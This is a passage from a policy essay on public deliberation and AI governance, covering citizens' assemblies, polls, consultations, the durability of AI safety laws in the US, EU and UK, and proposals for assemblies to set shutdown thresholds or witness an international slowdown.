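The Swiss and Belgian panels partly support this prediction. Their members said they cared about human control, but in Switzerland this concern did not lead to a specific proposal. None of California's three main themes was about loss of control, although rules on safe use could include it. CeSIA searched submissions to the UN consultation and found that few mentioned loss of control.

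The company forums and the juries on a single use of AI were given questions that left almost no room for the subject, so they are not a fair test. Only two or three exercises had a remit broad enough for members to raise it, and their organisers chose different speakers and methods.

One recent inquiry was directly about AI risk. Project Save the World, a campaign group, held a five-week series of discussions for its members in late 2025. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that members registered themselves and agreed to study at home before each session. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) includes a proposal for a global assembly chosen by lottery. The participants were campaign group members who chose to take part, so the inquiry can't show what a cross-section of the public would recommend.

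Organisers influence the result whether they include a session on human extinction or leave it out. The Swiss survey suggests that a fair rule is to brief members on every concern most of the public already has. By that rule, the Swiss members should have heard about loss of control, ideally from one specialist who takes it seriously and another who doubts it. Organisers could test the effect of such a session by running several juries and including it in only half of them. If the juries with and without the session proposed equally few safeguards against loss of control, a lack of information would not be the main reason.

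### What polls measure

Polls usually find majorities for regulating AI. In the Swiss survey, 70 per cent wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly, and 12 per cent disagreed. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In another American poll that year, 64 per cent said nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which commissioned that poll, campaigns for such limits.

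A poll is the better guide to how common a view is. If both Swiss groups had been random samples, the margin of error would have been about 4 percentage points for the 734 respondents and 15 for the 40 members. The real uncertainty is larger for both, because only about a tenth of the people contacted filled in the questionnaire. Pollsters can also ask the same question every year to see how opinion changes, for example after the attack on Hugging Face.

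Survey respondents can say they worry about everything on a list. Majorities of the Swiss respondents were very concerned about hacking, deepfakes, privacy, uncontrollable AI and jobs. The assembly members had to choose, so they reduced eight groups of issues to five, argued about which mattered most, and then wrote proposals for what should be done. Those proposals show what 40 people thought was worth asking for after four days of work. Someone would have to survey the public again to learn how many others agree.

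A majority can also support "regulation" even if no particular bill has majority support. A supporter might want companies to report accidents, or might want to ban superintelligence. An assembly can determine which of these its members prefer and what they would give up for it. A minister who wants to know whether voters would accept a finished proposal needs a poll about that proposal, preferably one that mentions its drawbacks.

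### What happens to open comments

Governments more often ask for written comments, which is cheaper than either method. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) studied three such consultations. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI in 2023. In early 2024, Colombia received 73 on a national plan for AI, and the US received 326 on whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). That is about one comment for every 50,000 Australians, 700,000 Colombians and a million Americans.

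The respondents were not a cross-section of the public either. More than half of Colombia's respondents were academics. Individuals sent 74 per cent of the American comments, but most answered only a few of the nine main questions and their 52 sub-questions. The US agency did little to publicise the consultation beyond speeches at Washington think tanks and an official notice.

Colombia allowed just over a week for comments and published its final plan six days after the deadline. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had analysed the comments carefully and used relevant ones. But they found that the plan kept the draft's structure and content and did not show what had changed. The US agency mentioned the comments it received in its report but didn't explain how they had influenced it.

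Australia did better. It held a town hall and several round tables, published a summary of the comments, and responded to some submissions by name. It also set up a temporary expert group to help design safeguards, which many respondents had wanted. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive, because none really changed its policies in response to comments. That seems harsh on Australia, and a government can have good reasons to reject advice from a few hundred self-selected people. But if it doesn't give those reasons, respondents can't tell whether anyone read their comments. In OECD countries, only 32 per cent of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

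### Ireland's proposed assembly

Ireland could become the first country to hold a national citizens' assembly on AI at its parliament's request. In December 2025 the Irish parliament's committee on AI recommended a Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence, Digitalisation and Technology, one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025). The committee also wanted a national register of AI risks and hoped both houses would debate its report.

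The government had not set up the assembly by 9 June 2026, when the committee repeated the recommendation in a second report. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, as saying that the scale of change AI will bring justifies an assembly. Fine Gael is a governing party, so the pressure comes partly from the government's own side.

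If the assembly goes ahead, its obvious audience will be parliament's AI committee, which already exists and wants to become permanent. Ireland's climate assembly had to wait for parliament to create a committee. However, the proposed title is very broad, and Geoghegan's case for the assembly rests mainly on jobs, public services and young people's safety online. Unless the government names frontier AI in the remit, members could spend every weekend on schools and workplaces and never reach it.

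## What makes a policy last

If Ireland's assembly on AI meets and its work leads to a law, the next government could still repeal that law, delay it or stop paying the people who enforce it. By then, voters may have forgotten why anyone wanted the law.

*Reforms at Risk*, by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, examines why some American reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and other fields lasted after they became law and others fell apart. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, points out that these reforms were of the most difficult kind because they served the general public, had no powerful groups behind them and often had some against them. Rules to prevent an AI catastrophe fit that description well.

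### What keeps a law in place

Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and removed many special tax exemptions in 1986. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, explain why only the first reform lasted. The airline law closed the agency that had protected established airlines from competition, so those airlines had no agency to ask for their privileges back. The tax law did not change Congress's rules for passing tax bills, so lobbyists kept asking for exemptions and got them over the years.

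The legal form of a policy also affects how easily opponents can undo it. An American president can revoke an executive order with a signature, while repealing a statute requires both houses of Congress to agree, usually with the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. But opponents can also cut a statute's funding without repealing it.

A policy is more likely to last if several parties support it. Patashnik's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (Washington Monthly, 2020) discusses a study of 111 notable repeals by Congress between 1877 and 2012. Laws that got votes from both parties were less likely to be repealed than laws that got the same number of votes from one party. A major law's risk of repeal rose for about ten years after it passed, then dropped sharply.

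A large majority is not enough to make a policy last, though. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to add prescription drugs to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and charged the richest pensioners up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would pay the maximum. Even poorer pensioners, who stood to gain the most, turned against the law, and Congress repealed it about a year later.

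People defend a policy more readily once they can see what it gives them. Medicare was running within a year of its passage in 1965. Social Security began collecting taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay retirement benefits until 1942, and Congress had to start payments in 1940 and make them more generous to secure support for the program. Support for AI safety rules is harder to build because voters can't see the main benefit, which is preventing a disaster, while companies can add up everything the rules cost them.

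An independent body can keep a policy going when ministers lose interest, as central banks do, but only if somebody keeps paying for it. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, they stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, and Denmark's government later did much the same to its Board of Technology. Private investment also gives a policy some protection. Companies that have spent money complying with a rule may prefer it to a new one, and firms that earn money from a rule, such as auditors, have a reason to defend it.

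*How long do policy changes matter*, which is mainly about referendums in American states, finds no evidence that policies build their own support or that people change their minds after a policy passes. Its best explanation for why policies last is that people stop thinking about the subject once the vote is over. Laws may therefore often last because nobody gets round to repealing them. An AI law can't be expected to last for that reason, because AI is constantly in the news and AI companies employ people to keep track of the rules.

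### Biden's executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had almost none of these protections. It required companies to tell the government when they were training very large models and to share the results of safety tests. White House officials wrote it after talking to companies, academics and safety advocates, when Congress was unlikely to pass anything similar. Industry groups and Republicans objected that it would slow American companies down, and the Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal it. The public had no direct part in the order, although agencies asked for comments on some of the tasks it gave them, including whether developers should publish model weights.

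Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Advocates had secured it through their access to one administration, and they lost that access with the election.

Some of the order's effects outlasted it. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, state legislators copied the order's method of deciding which models to cover in their own bills, based on the amount of computation used in training. The US AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration set up soon after the order, still exists as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By mid-2026 it had agreements with five companies to test models before release. Changing its name and emphasis may have helped it survive. Whittlestone argues that governments with little interest in AI safety may still want to monitor what AI can do, for the sake of national security or economic growth.

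Until Congress puts it into law, the next president could drop the Trump administration's AI oversight as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's. An order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a model's release, would in effect formalise what the administration is already doing.

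### California's two bills

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024 with the backing of several AI safety groups. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down completely. It also placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. OpenAI, Google, Meta, many investors and some Democrats in Congress opposed it. Both sides commissioned polls of Californians, and the differently worded questions produced opposite results, but nobody asked a group of residents to study the bill.

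Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, he was concerned that the bill was too broad and did not match its rules to the risk. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes another criticism, that the bill's fixed threshold could end up covering routine models and missing smaller ones that developers had trained more efficiently.

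Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. They published a draft, took public comments and reported in June 2025. Three months later he signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and is still in force. Its main provisions require developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report serious incidents, and give legal protection to employees who raise concerns (Center Forward, 2026). Anthropic endorsed the bill, while industry associations generally wanted a single federal standard instead. The New Republic calls the signing the end of "a years-long lobbying battle".

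SB 53 will probably last longer than SB 1047 would have, partly because it requires less. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and legislators added compulsory outside audits in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote. CSIS finds that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that resemble what the industry already does. A company that already publishes a safety policy has little reason to pay for a campaign against a law that requires one.

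Whether SB 53 is also worth keeping depends on how people use the disclosures. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the law as a choice of transparency over limits on what models can do, in the belief that future policy will need the information. If that belief is right, the law could help justify stricter rules later. But it could also give legislators an excuse not to pass them.

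### New York, Illinois and the federal override

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. Its sponsor in the state assembly was Alex Bores, who later lost the congressional primary that drew so much AI money. Legislators passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version in December after technology companies lobbied against it. The first draft required outside audits, which met fierce opposition and are not in the signed law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident once the law takes effect in January 2027. As in California, advocates and companies did most of the arguing, and no lay panel seems to have considered the bill.

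Illinois has since gone further with SB 315, which requires outside audits of large developers, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The three states' laws are otherwise nearly identical, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard. Auditing firms could become the organised beneficiaries that AI safety rules usually lack. They would have a financial reason to defend the audit requirement even if it turned out to be useless.

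All three laws had been enacted by October 2026 (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), despite several federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. State attorneys general from both parties had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and Congress dropped it in July 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order to challenge such laws in court and restrict some federal funding for states that had them. An executive order can't itself override a state law (Kelley Drye, *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*).

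The Justice Department set up a task force for these lawsuits in January 2026 but had not filed any when Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) appeared. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, and the department joined the case two weeks later, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. Colorado had already postponed the law's start to the end of June. The state had repealed the law by mid-July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

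Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte's June draft of the Great American AI Act proposed safety rules in exchange for suspending state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws so broadly. In September, ARI and its allies asked the Senate for federal minimum standards that states could exceed. None of the three main bills before Congress in December would override stronger state laws.

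That is a considerable change in a year, but a later Congress could still override the state laws. Their best protection may be that companies adapt to them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, and a company that has done so gains less from a repeal.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 while Trump is still president, so a federal law will need some agreement between the parties. That should reduce the risk of repeal. But Patashnik and Zelizer cite research finding that laws passed when one party controlled the government were more likely to keep their original form than laws passed under divided control, perhaps because compromises include more provisions that each party wants to change.

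### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the hardest of these measures to repeal, because repeal would need a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 after an open consultation that drew more than 1,200 responses. Members of the European Parliament later pressed for rules on the models behind chatbots. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for those models in late 2023, and European AI companies also lobbied against them. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Belgium's citizens' panel came too late to affect it.

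The Act applies in stages. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices, were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. Companies asked for more time, and the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. So a law that passed by a huge majority was weakened, at least temporarily, before these duties took effect.

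Congress and the courts similarly removed or cut back several of the most important provisions of the Affordable Care Act, America's 2010 health insurance reform, including some that had never taken effect (Scheffler 2024). Scheffler attributes this partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", meaning that choices that help a law to pass can make it easier to undo. A late start, for example, makes a bill less alarming to those who will have to pay, but it also gives them time to organise against it. Most of the SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the bills now in Congress, would not apply for 18 months.

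The rules that matter most for frontier AI fared better. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. By the time the amendment passed, developers were complying and the Commission had an office to supervise them. CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state's. The GW Regulatory Studies Center suggests that the American approach may be easier to sustain because it is narrower.

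### Britain's Climate Change Act

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 came from a mass campaign, work by experts and a deal between parties. Friends of the Earth launched the campaign, called the Big Ask, in May 2005. lgonza and a co-author report that about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs and that 412 MPs, or 64 per cent, signed a motion of support. An MP risks little by signing such a motion. But the Conservative leader, David Cameron, backed the idea in opposition, which made it hard for the Labour government to refuse. The government announced a bill 18 months after the campaign began.

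Specialists shaped the law. A former Friends of the Earth campaigner, Bryony Worthington, was among the main drafters. The bill aimed to cut emissions by 60 per cent by 2050, and ministers raised this to 80 per cent on the advice of a new expert committee. The Act sets a limit on emissions for each five-year period, and the committee reports to parliament on whether the government is keeping to these limits. MPs passed the bill by 463 votes to 3. Ordinary people had pushed for a law but hadn't deliberated about what should be in it.

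The Act has survived two changes of governing party, in 2010 and 2024, and a Conservative government strengthened its target to net zero in 2019. But in October 2025 the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised to repeal it, and Reform UK wants to abandon net zero, so the Act may not survive if Labour loses power.

The Act's risk of repeal should have fallen sharply after 2018 if it followed the American pattern. The committee and wind farm investors still have reasons to defend it, but voters notice its costs on their energy bills more easily than its benefits. An AI law passed almost unanimously after a frightening incident could lose its cross-party support in the same way.

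### Would a law based on an assembly last longer?

No binding law on frontier AI appears to rest on a citizens' assembly, so nobody knows how such a law would fare after an election. Taiwan's 2024 law on fraudulent advertisements is the closest case, but it deals with a much narrower problem. Any claim about how long such a law would last therefore has to draw on other policy areas and on what generally keeps laws in place.

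An assembly doesn't create an agency, paid beneficiaries or companies with money invested, and its members disperse when it ends. It could help win support across parties, especially if they agree beforehand to consider its advice, as they did in Ireland. It might also make a law harder to dismiss as the work of lobbyists. But the public probably won't become attached to a policy if few people have heard of the assembly. Support for British Columbia's voting reform fell steeply as memories of its assembly faded.

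France's climate law came out of the best-known citizens' assembly of recent years, but lawmakers began undoing parts of it within five years. Ireland's removal of the abortion ban from its constitution is more secure, mostly because only another referendum could put the ban back there. Parliament could still restrict abortion by ordinary law.

### Speed against survival

Suppose that campaigners for an AI law can choose between two routes. With a quick campaign aimed at ministers, they have a 30 per cent chance of getting the law, which then has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each change of government. If they start with an assembly and build support in every party, their chance of getting the law is only 10 per cent, but it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each change. The numbers are invented. For either route,

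chance that the law is in force = chance of passing × (chance of surviving one change)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of changes of government since it passed.

| Changes of government | Quick route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 9% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 7.3% |

The slow route moves ahead only at the second change of governing party, and then only narrowly. How soon that happens depends on the country. The party holding the White House changed in 2017, 2021 and 2025, so an American law could face two changes within a few years. A British law passed in 1998 did not face its second until 2024.

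The timing of the danger also matters. If an AI system escapes human control before the first change of government, the quick route is three times as likely as the slow one to have a law in force. If it escapes after the third change, the slow route is almost twice as likely to have one. If we have no idea when the escape will happen and treat the four periods in the table as equally likely, the chance of having a law in force averages 14 per cent for the quick route and 8.6 per cent for the slow one. With these numbers, the slow route's average is higher only if the danger is spread over nine or more such periods.

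The example treats the two laws as equally good and available at the same time, but an assembly takes months to organise. It also assumes that campaigners get only one attempt. They could try again after a repeal, though a party that has just campaigned against a law may be harder to persuade the second time.

The survival rates matter most, and they may depend more on a policy's legal form than on who was consulted. Patashnik and Zelizer cite an estimate that a new American spending programme has about a 1 per cent chance of ending in each of its first ten years. About 90 per cent therefore survive the decade (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). If campaigners could get a statute that durable by the quick route, with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each change of government, it would stay three times as likely to be in force as the slow route's law, however many changes there were. AI rules would probably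 survive less often than spending programmes, because they impose costs on companies without paying anyone benefits. Even a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next change is too optimistic for an executive order that the other party has promised to revoke.

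## Which decisions suit experts and which suit the public

A law on AI risk involves many separate decisions, and they don't all have to go to the same people. A forum post, *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, divides the work into four tasks:

- An assembly states what society values and how much risk it will bear.
- Specialists diagnose technical incidents.
- Officials respond to emergencies, within limits that an assembly helped to set beforehand.
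- An assembly reviews afterwards whether the officials acted legitimately.

This division leaves the assembly with work before and after an emergency, when taking several months does little harm.

### Four decisions

Suppose a law requires developers to stop training a model once it might be able to escape human control. Specialists can't say exactly when to stop until someone has decided how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *C* be the cost of stopping a safe model, *L* the loss from continuing with a dangerous one, and *p* the probability that the model is dangerous. Stopping is better when

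*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or in other words *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If assembly members think a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless halt, training should stop when the probability of danger passes 1 per cent. If they think it is only nine times as bad, the limit is 10 per cent.

The members' job of supplying a value overlaps with the specialists' job of supplying a fact. No test measures *p* directly, so specialists have to choose which tests to run and which results count as warnings. Some members might also reconsider their ratio if they learned that a 1 per cent limit would halt 20 of next year's 25 largest training runs. They would need to propose a limit, hear which runs it would stop, and then revise it, perhaps more than once.

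An emergency shutdown, such as the one Alex Sobel's amendment would allow, leaves no time to consult an assembly. But members could decide in advance who may give the order, how much evidence that person needs, which hospital systems must stay on, and when the order expires unless parliament renews it. A phrase like "large-scale threat" would still leave a minister to make a value judgement during the emergency. Members could narrow that judgement by working through examples, such as whether they would accept a day without online banking to stop a system that would probably do no harm.

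The members who review the minister's decision would need to see the advice the minister received. Ideally, they should judge the decision before learning how the emergency turned out, because a shutdown that proved unnecessary may still have been right given the evidence at the time.

Some rules depend on information that nobody should publish, such as how a model helped a tester plan a biological attack. Without seeing the details, an assembly could decide which kinds of help are unacceptable, and specialists with security clearance could apply the rule. Members could also decide which information developers may withhold, since some secrecy protects a company's lead over competitors more than the public's safety.

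An international slowdown fits the division between expert and public decisions least well. An assembly can say what people would give up for a slowdown and for how long, and specialists can check whether developers comply, but only governments can agree to one.

| Decision | Assembly's part | Specialists' part | Who gives the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for stopping training | How bad a missed danger is compared with a needless halt | Testing models and estimating the danger | Regulator |
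| Emergency shutdown | Limits in advance, review afterwards | Diagnosing the incident | Minister |
| Rule based on secret information | Which dangers are unacceptable, what developers may withhold | Applying the rule to secret evidence | Regulator |
| International slowdown | What people would give up, and for how long | Checking compliance | Governments |

### Landemore's three tiers

Hélène Landemore's plan to ask the whole world what it wants from AI has three tiers. The first, a consultation through AI models, would produce a short draft within months of what people want AI to do and what it must never do. Landemore would also break the results down by region so that, for example, a Western emphasis on data privacy didn't hide Africa's and India's greater interest in economic development.

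Participants in the next tier, the online deliberation, would correct the draft. Meta tried something similar in 2022, when nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality.

The slowest tier consists of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations. The global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

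Landemore accepts that a text based on an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy, but expects the slower tiers to correct it before it becomes fixed. That may be optimistic, because whoever writes a first draft influences what everyone else discusses, and AI companies would run the drafting stage.

### Pacing AI as a stag hunt

The plan is mainly about what AI is for. In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang addressed how fast companies should develop it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for a slower pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed within hours. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to back an international slowdown.

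Landemore and Tang see two races, one between companies and one between countries. In their view, American companies use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a situation in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but anyone who cooperates alone does worst. The name comes from a story of Rousseau's. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each is tempted to leave and catch a hare. In this table of invented payoffs, your own payoff comes first:

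| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You slow down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **You race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If your rival slows down, you get 4 by slowing down too and only 3 by racing. If your rival races, you get 2 by racing and nothing by slowing down. So each side does best by copying the other, and both outcomes are stable. If *p* is the probability that your rival slows down, slowing down is better for you when

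4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or in other words *p* > 2/3

A slowdown is harder to coordinate when more companies are involved. If a company has four rivals, any one of which could ruin the slowdown by racing, it might think each has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back. The chance that all four hold back is then 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, just short of the two-thirds the company needs.

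All this depends on the payoffs. If racing while your rival slows down were worth 5 instead of 3, you would do better to race no matter what your rival did. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance would not solve. Landemore and Tang argue that AI is different because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader.

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes US president Donald Trump as saying in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that believes this may value a lead above a shared slowdown. The American public may have different preferences. In five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites another poll in which 63 per cent favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction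 to allow time for safeguards. But people who want a slowdown may change their minds if China races on, so an assembly could consider both the case where it does and the case where it doesn't.

### Could an assembly reassure rivals?

Landemore and Tang think rivals need verification and a witness that all sides find credible before they can trust one another to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the limits they check, so a rival government has little reason to believe the evaluators. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and governments.

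In a true stag hunt, a witness doesn't need the power to punish anyone, because each side wants to slow down if it knows the other is doing so. But the witness must be good at detecting cheating. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is slowing down, and the witness then reports that it is. Suppose also that the witness would say this 90 per cent of the time if it were true, and 30 per cent of the time if the rival were secretly racing. The probability rises to

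0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15) = 75 per cent

which is enough to make slowing down worthwhile. If the witness missed secret racing 60 per cent of the time, the probability would rise only to 60 per cent, and the government would do better to race.

Finding a hidden training run is a technical job, so members of a citizens' assembly would have to rely on inspectors. If the Chinese government doesn't trust the inspectors, it probably won't trust 100 lay people who repeat the inspectors' findings.

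An assembly could still make a slowdown easier to agree on. Members could define in advance which acts would break the agreement, help choose inspectors from a list both governments accept, and question those inspectors in public. They could also make cheating more embarrassing, though probably more so for a government that has to win elections. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement would also need penalties, which an assembly can't impose.

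### Is an assembly too slow?

Setting limits in advance is the simplest answer to the objection that assemblies are too slow, but it works only for emergencies that somebody foresaw. A standing assembly could also deal with some surprises. Paris has had a permanent assembly of 100 residents, chosen by lot, since 2021, and in 2024 the city council adopted a set of measures on homelessness that the assembly had written. A standing assembly on AI would save the months it takes to recruit members, and they would already know the basics when a new question came up. But lobbyists would know whom to approach, and members who served for years would become less like the public. Replacing some of them regularly would help, although the new members would have to learn the basics.

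Organisers could also use existing assemblies. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes a body that would fund them to take up questions about AI. For example, it might ask a standing climate assembly to consider AI's environmental impact.

AI tools can save time in other parts of the process. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes an assembly of 50 randomly chosen residents of a Seoul district who discussed climate policy. Other citizens sent in opinions through an online platform, where AI helped them express their views clearly, showed which views were widely shared and summarised them for the assembly. The Carnegie Endowment argues that such tools could let tens of thousands of people take part while keeping small-group discussion. Having more participants would reduce sampling error but, as with GM Nation, would not correct the bias that arises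 when participants volunteer.

### Can AI agents deliberate for people?

A faster option is for AI agents to deliberate in people's place. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans each tried three ways of dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities. They argued with four AI agents themselves, had an agent interview them and then argue on their behalf, and gave their views to a single AI model that wrote the budget alone. On a scale of 1 to 10, they rated their satisfaction 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single model.

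The researchers, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, say that the agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure seems to come from a different questionnaire. On the scale above, the agents closed only about half of the gap:

(6.9 − 6.1) ÷ (7.6 − 6.1) ≈ 53 per cent

None of the participants discussed the budget with another person, so the study can't compare agents with a citizens' assembly. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a discussion with other people, half said they would prefer that and half preferred the agents.

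In 1,000 simulated discussions without human participants, AI agents talked about how to govern groups of AI agents. They agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. The researchers then had the agents divide a budget instead, because that task forced them to disagree. A government that relied on the earlier version could easily conclude that the public agreed about AI when it didn't.

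In another 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence on the result when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Of the models used, Anthropic's Claude produced the most influential agents. People who knew this could gain an unfair advantage, and 80 per cent of the human participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

People also miss part of the benefit of deliberation if an agent does it for them. Participants changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent represented them. The difference is small, but neither figure measures whether they understood the subject better. In an essay in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that replace people's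 own participation. On present evidence, agents are better suited to identifying questions for an assembly to discuss than to answering them on its behalf.

### How could citizens judge secret evidence?

If specialists apply a rule to secret evidence, the public has to trust that they aren't exaggerating or hiding the danger. A small group of citizens, drawn by lot and given security clearance, could check the evidence and report whether the specialists' public summary of it is fair. Each extra member would make a leak more likely, and vetting would exclude some people, perhaps including those who trust the government least.

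Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI agents could represent citizens in discussions that use secret information. In theory, an agent could learn a person's values in an interview, read evidence the person isn't allowed to see, and argue for what the person would want. Users of Habermolt, a system in which agents argue online for the people they represent, can read what their agents said and correct them. People represented in a secret discussion couldn't do this and would have to trust whoever runs the agent. Anthis and colleagues didn't test any secret or highly technical subjects.

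### Capture by organisers and companies

Capture is a particular danger for Landemore's plan because AI companies would ask the questions and their models would summarise the answers. Landemore cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 models with survey answers from 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any country. Landemore suggests having several models critique the draft to create a record of their disagreements, but concedes that a few companies would still control all of them. A stronger safeguard would be to give universities in different countries the anonymised answers and let them write their own summaries.

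Another response is to give citizens real power over the companies. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed adding a global citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or replacing the board's appointed members with one. This assembly could consider whether to build a more powerful model, a question company forums have not addressed. But it would cover only one company, which could fall behind rivals that had no assembly.

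*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a way to compare such arrangements by separating how far an organisation uses democratic processes to make its decisions from how good those processes are. A company's forum may have a fair sample and excellent briefing papers yet decide nothing, and publishing a rating for each would make that obvious.

Organisers can steer an assembly even if they don't work for a company. A standing body could reduce this risk if its members chose the subjects and some of the experts, though they would still depend on staff for advice about whom to invite.

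### No world government to act on the advice

Nobody can order both the US and China to slow down, so governments would have to agree to it, and the UN is the obvious place to do that. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes two AI institutions that the General Assembly set up in August 2025. A scientific panel assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets countries discuss it. According to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, officials said that the Dialogue would complement existing efforts rather than centralise them. Military uses of AI are one of the main reasons governments have for racing, but the officials said the Dialogue would not cover them.

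Landemore answers that a global text on AI could work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces. Governments and campaigners would cite it, and those who ignored it would damage their reputations. Countries that refused to take part could also lose access to joint research or favourable supplies of chips. Many states violate the declaration every day, as Landemore admits, and it took decades to gain influence. The threat of exclusion is also weakest against the US, whose companies lead the field and design most of the advanced chips.

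### The Citizens' Track and the UN Dialogue

The Citizens' Track is a campaign to connect public deliberations around the world to the UN's work on AI. Its white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, proposes that organizers of international AI meetings create "docking points", where delegates would have to hear and consider citizens' conclusions.

Tim Davies (2026) makes the requests more specific in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Before the first Dialogue, in July 2026, he asked the UN to give past citizens' panels speaking slots and to let groups deliberating elsewhere question delegates by video. He also asked it to choose questions for assemblies around the world to discuss before the 2027 meeting, and later to report how their answers had influenced the Dialogue.

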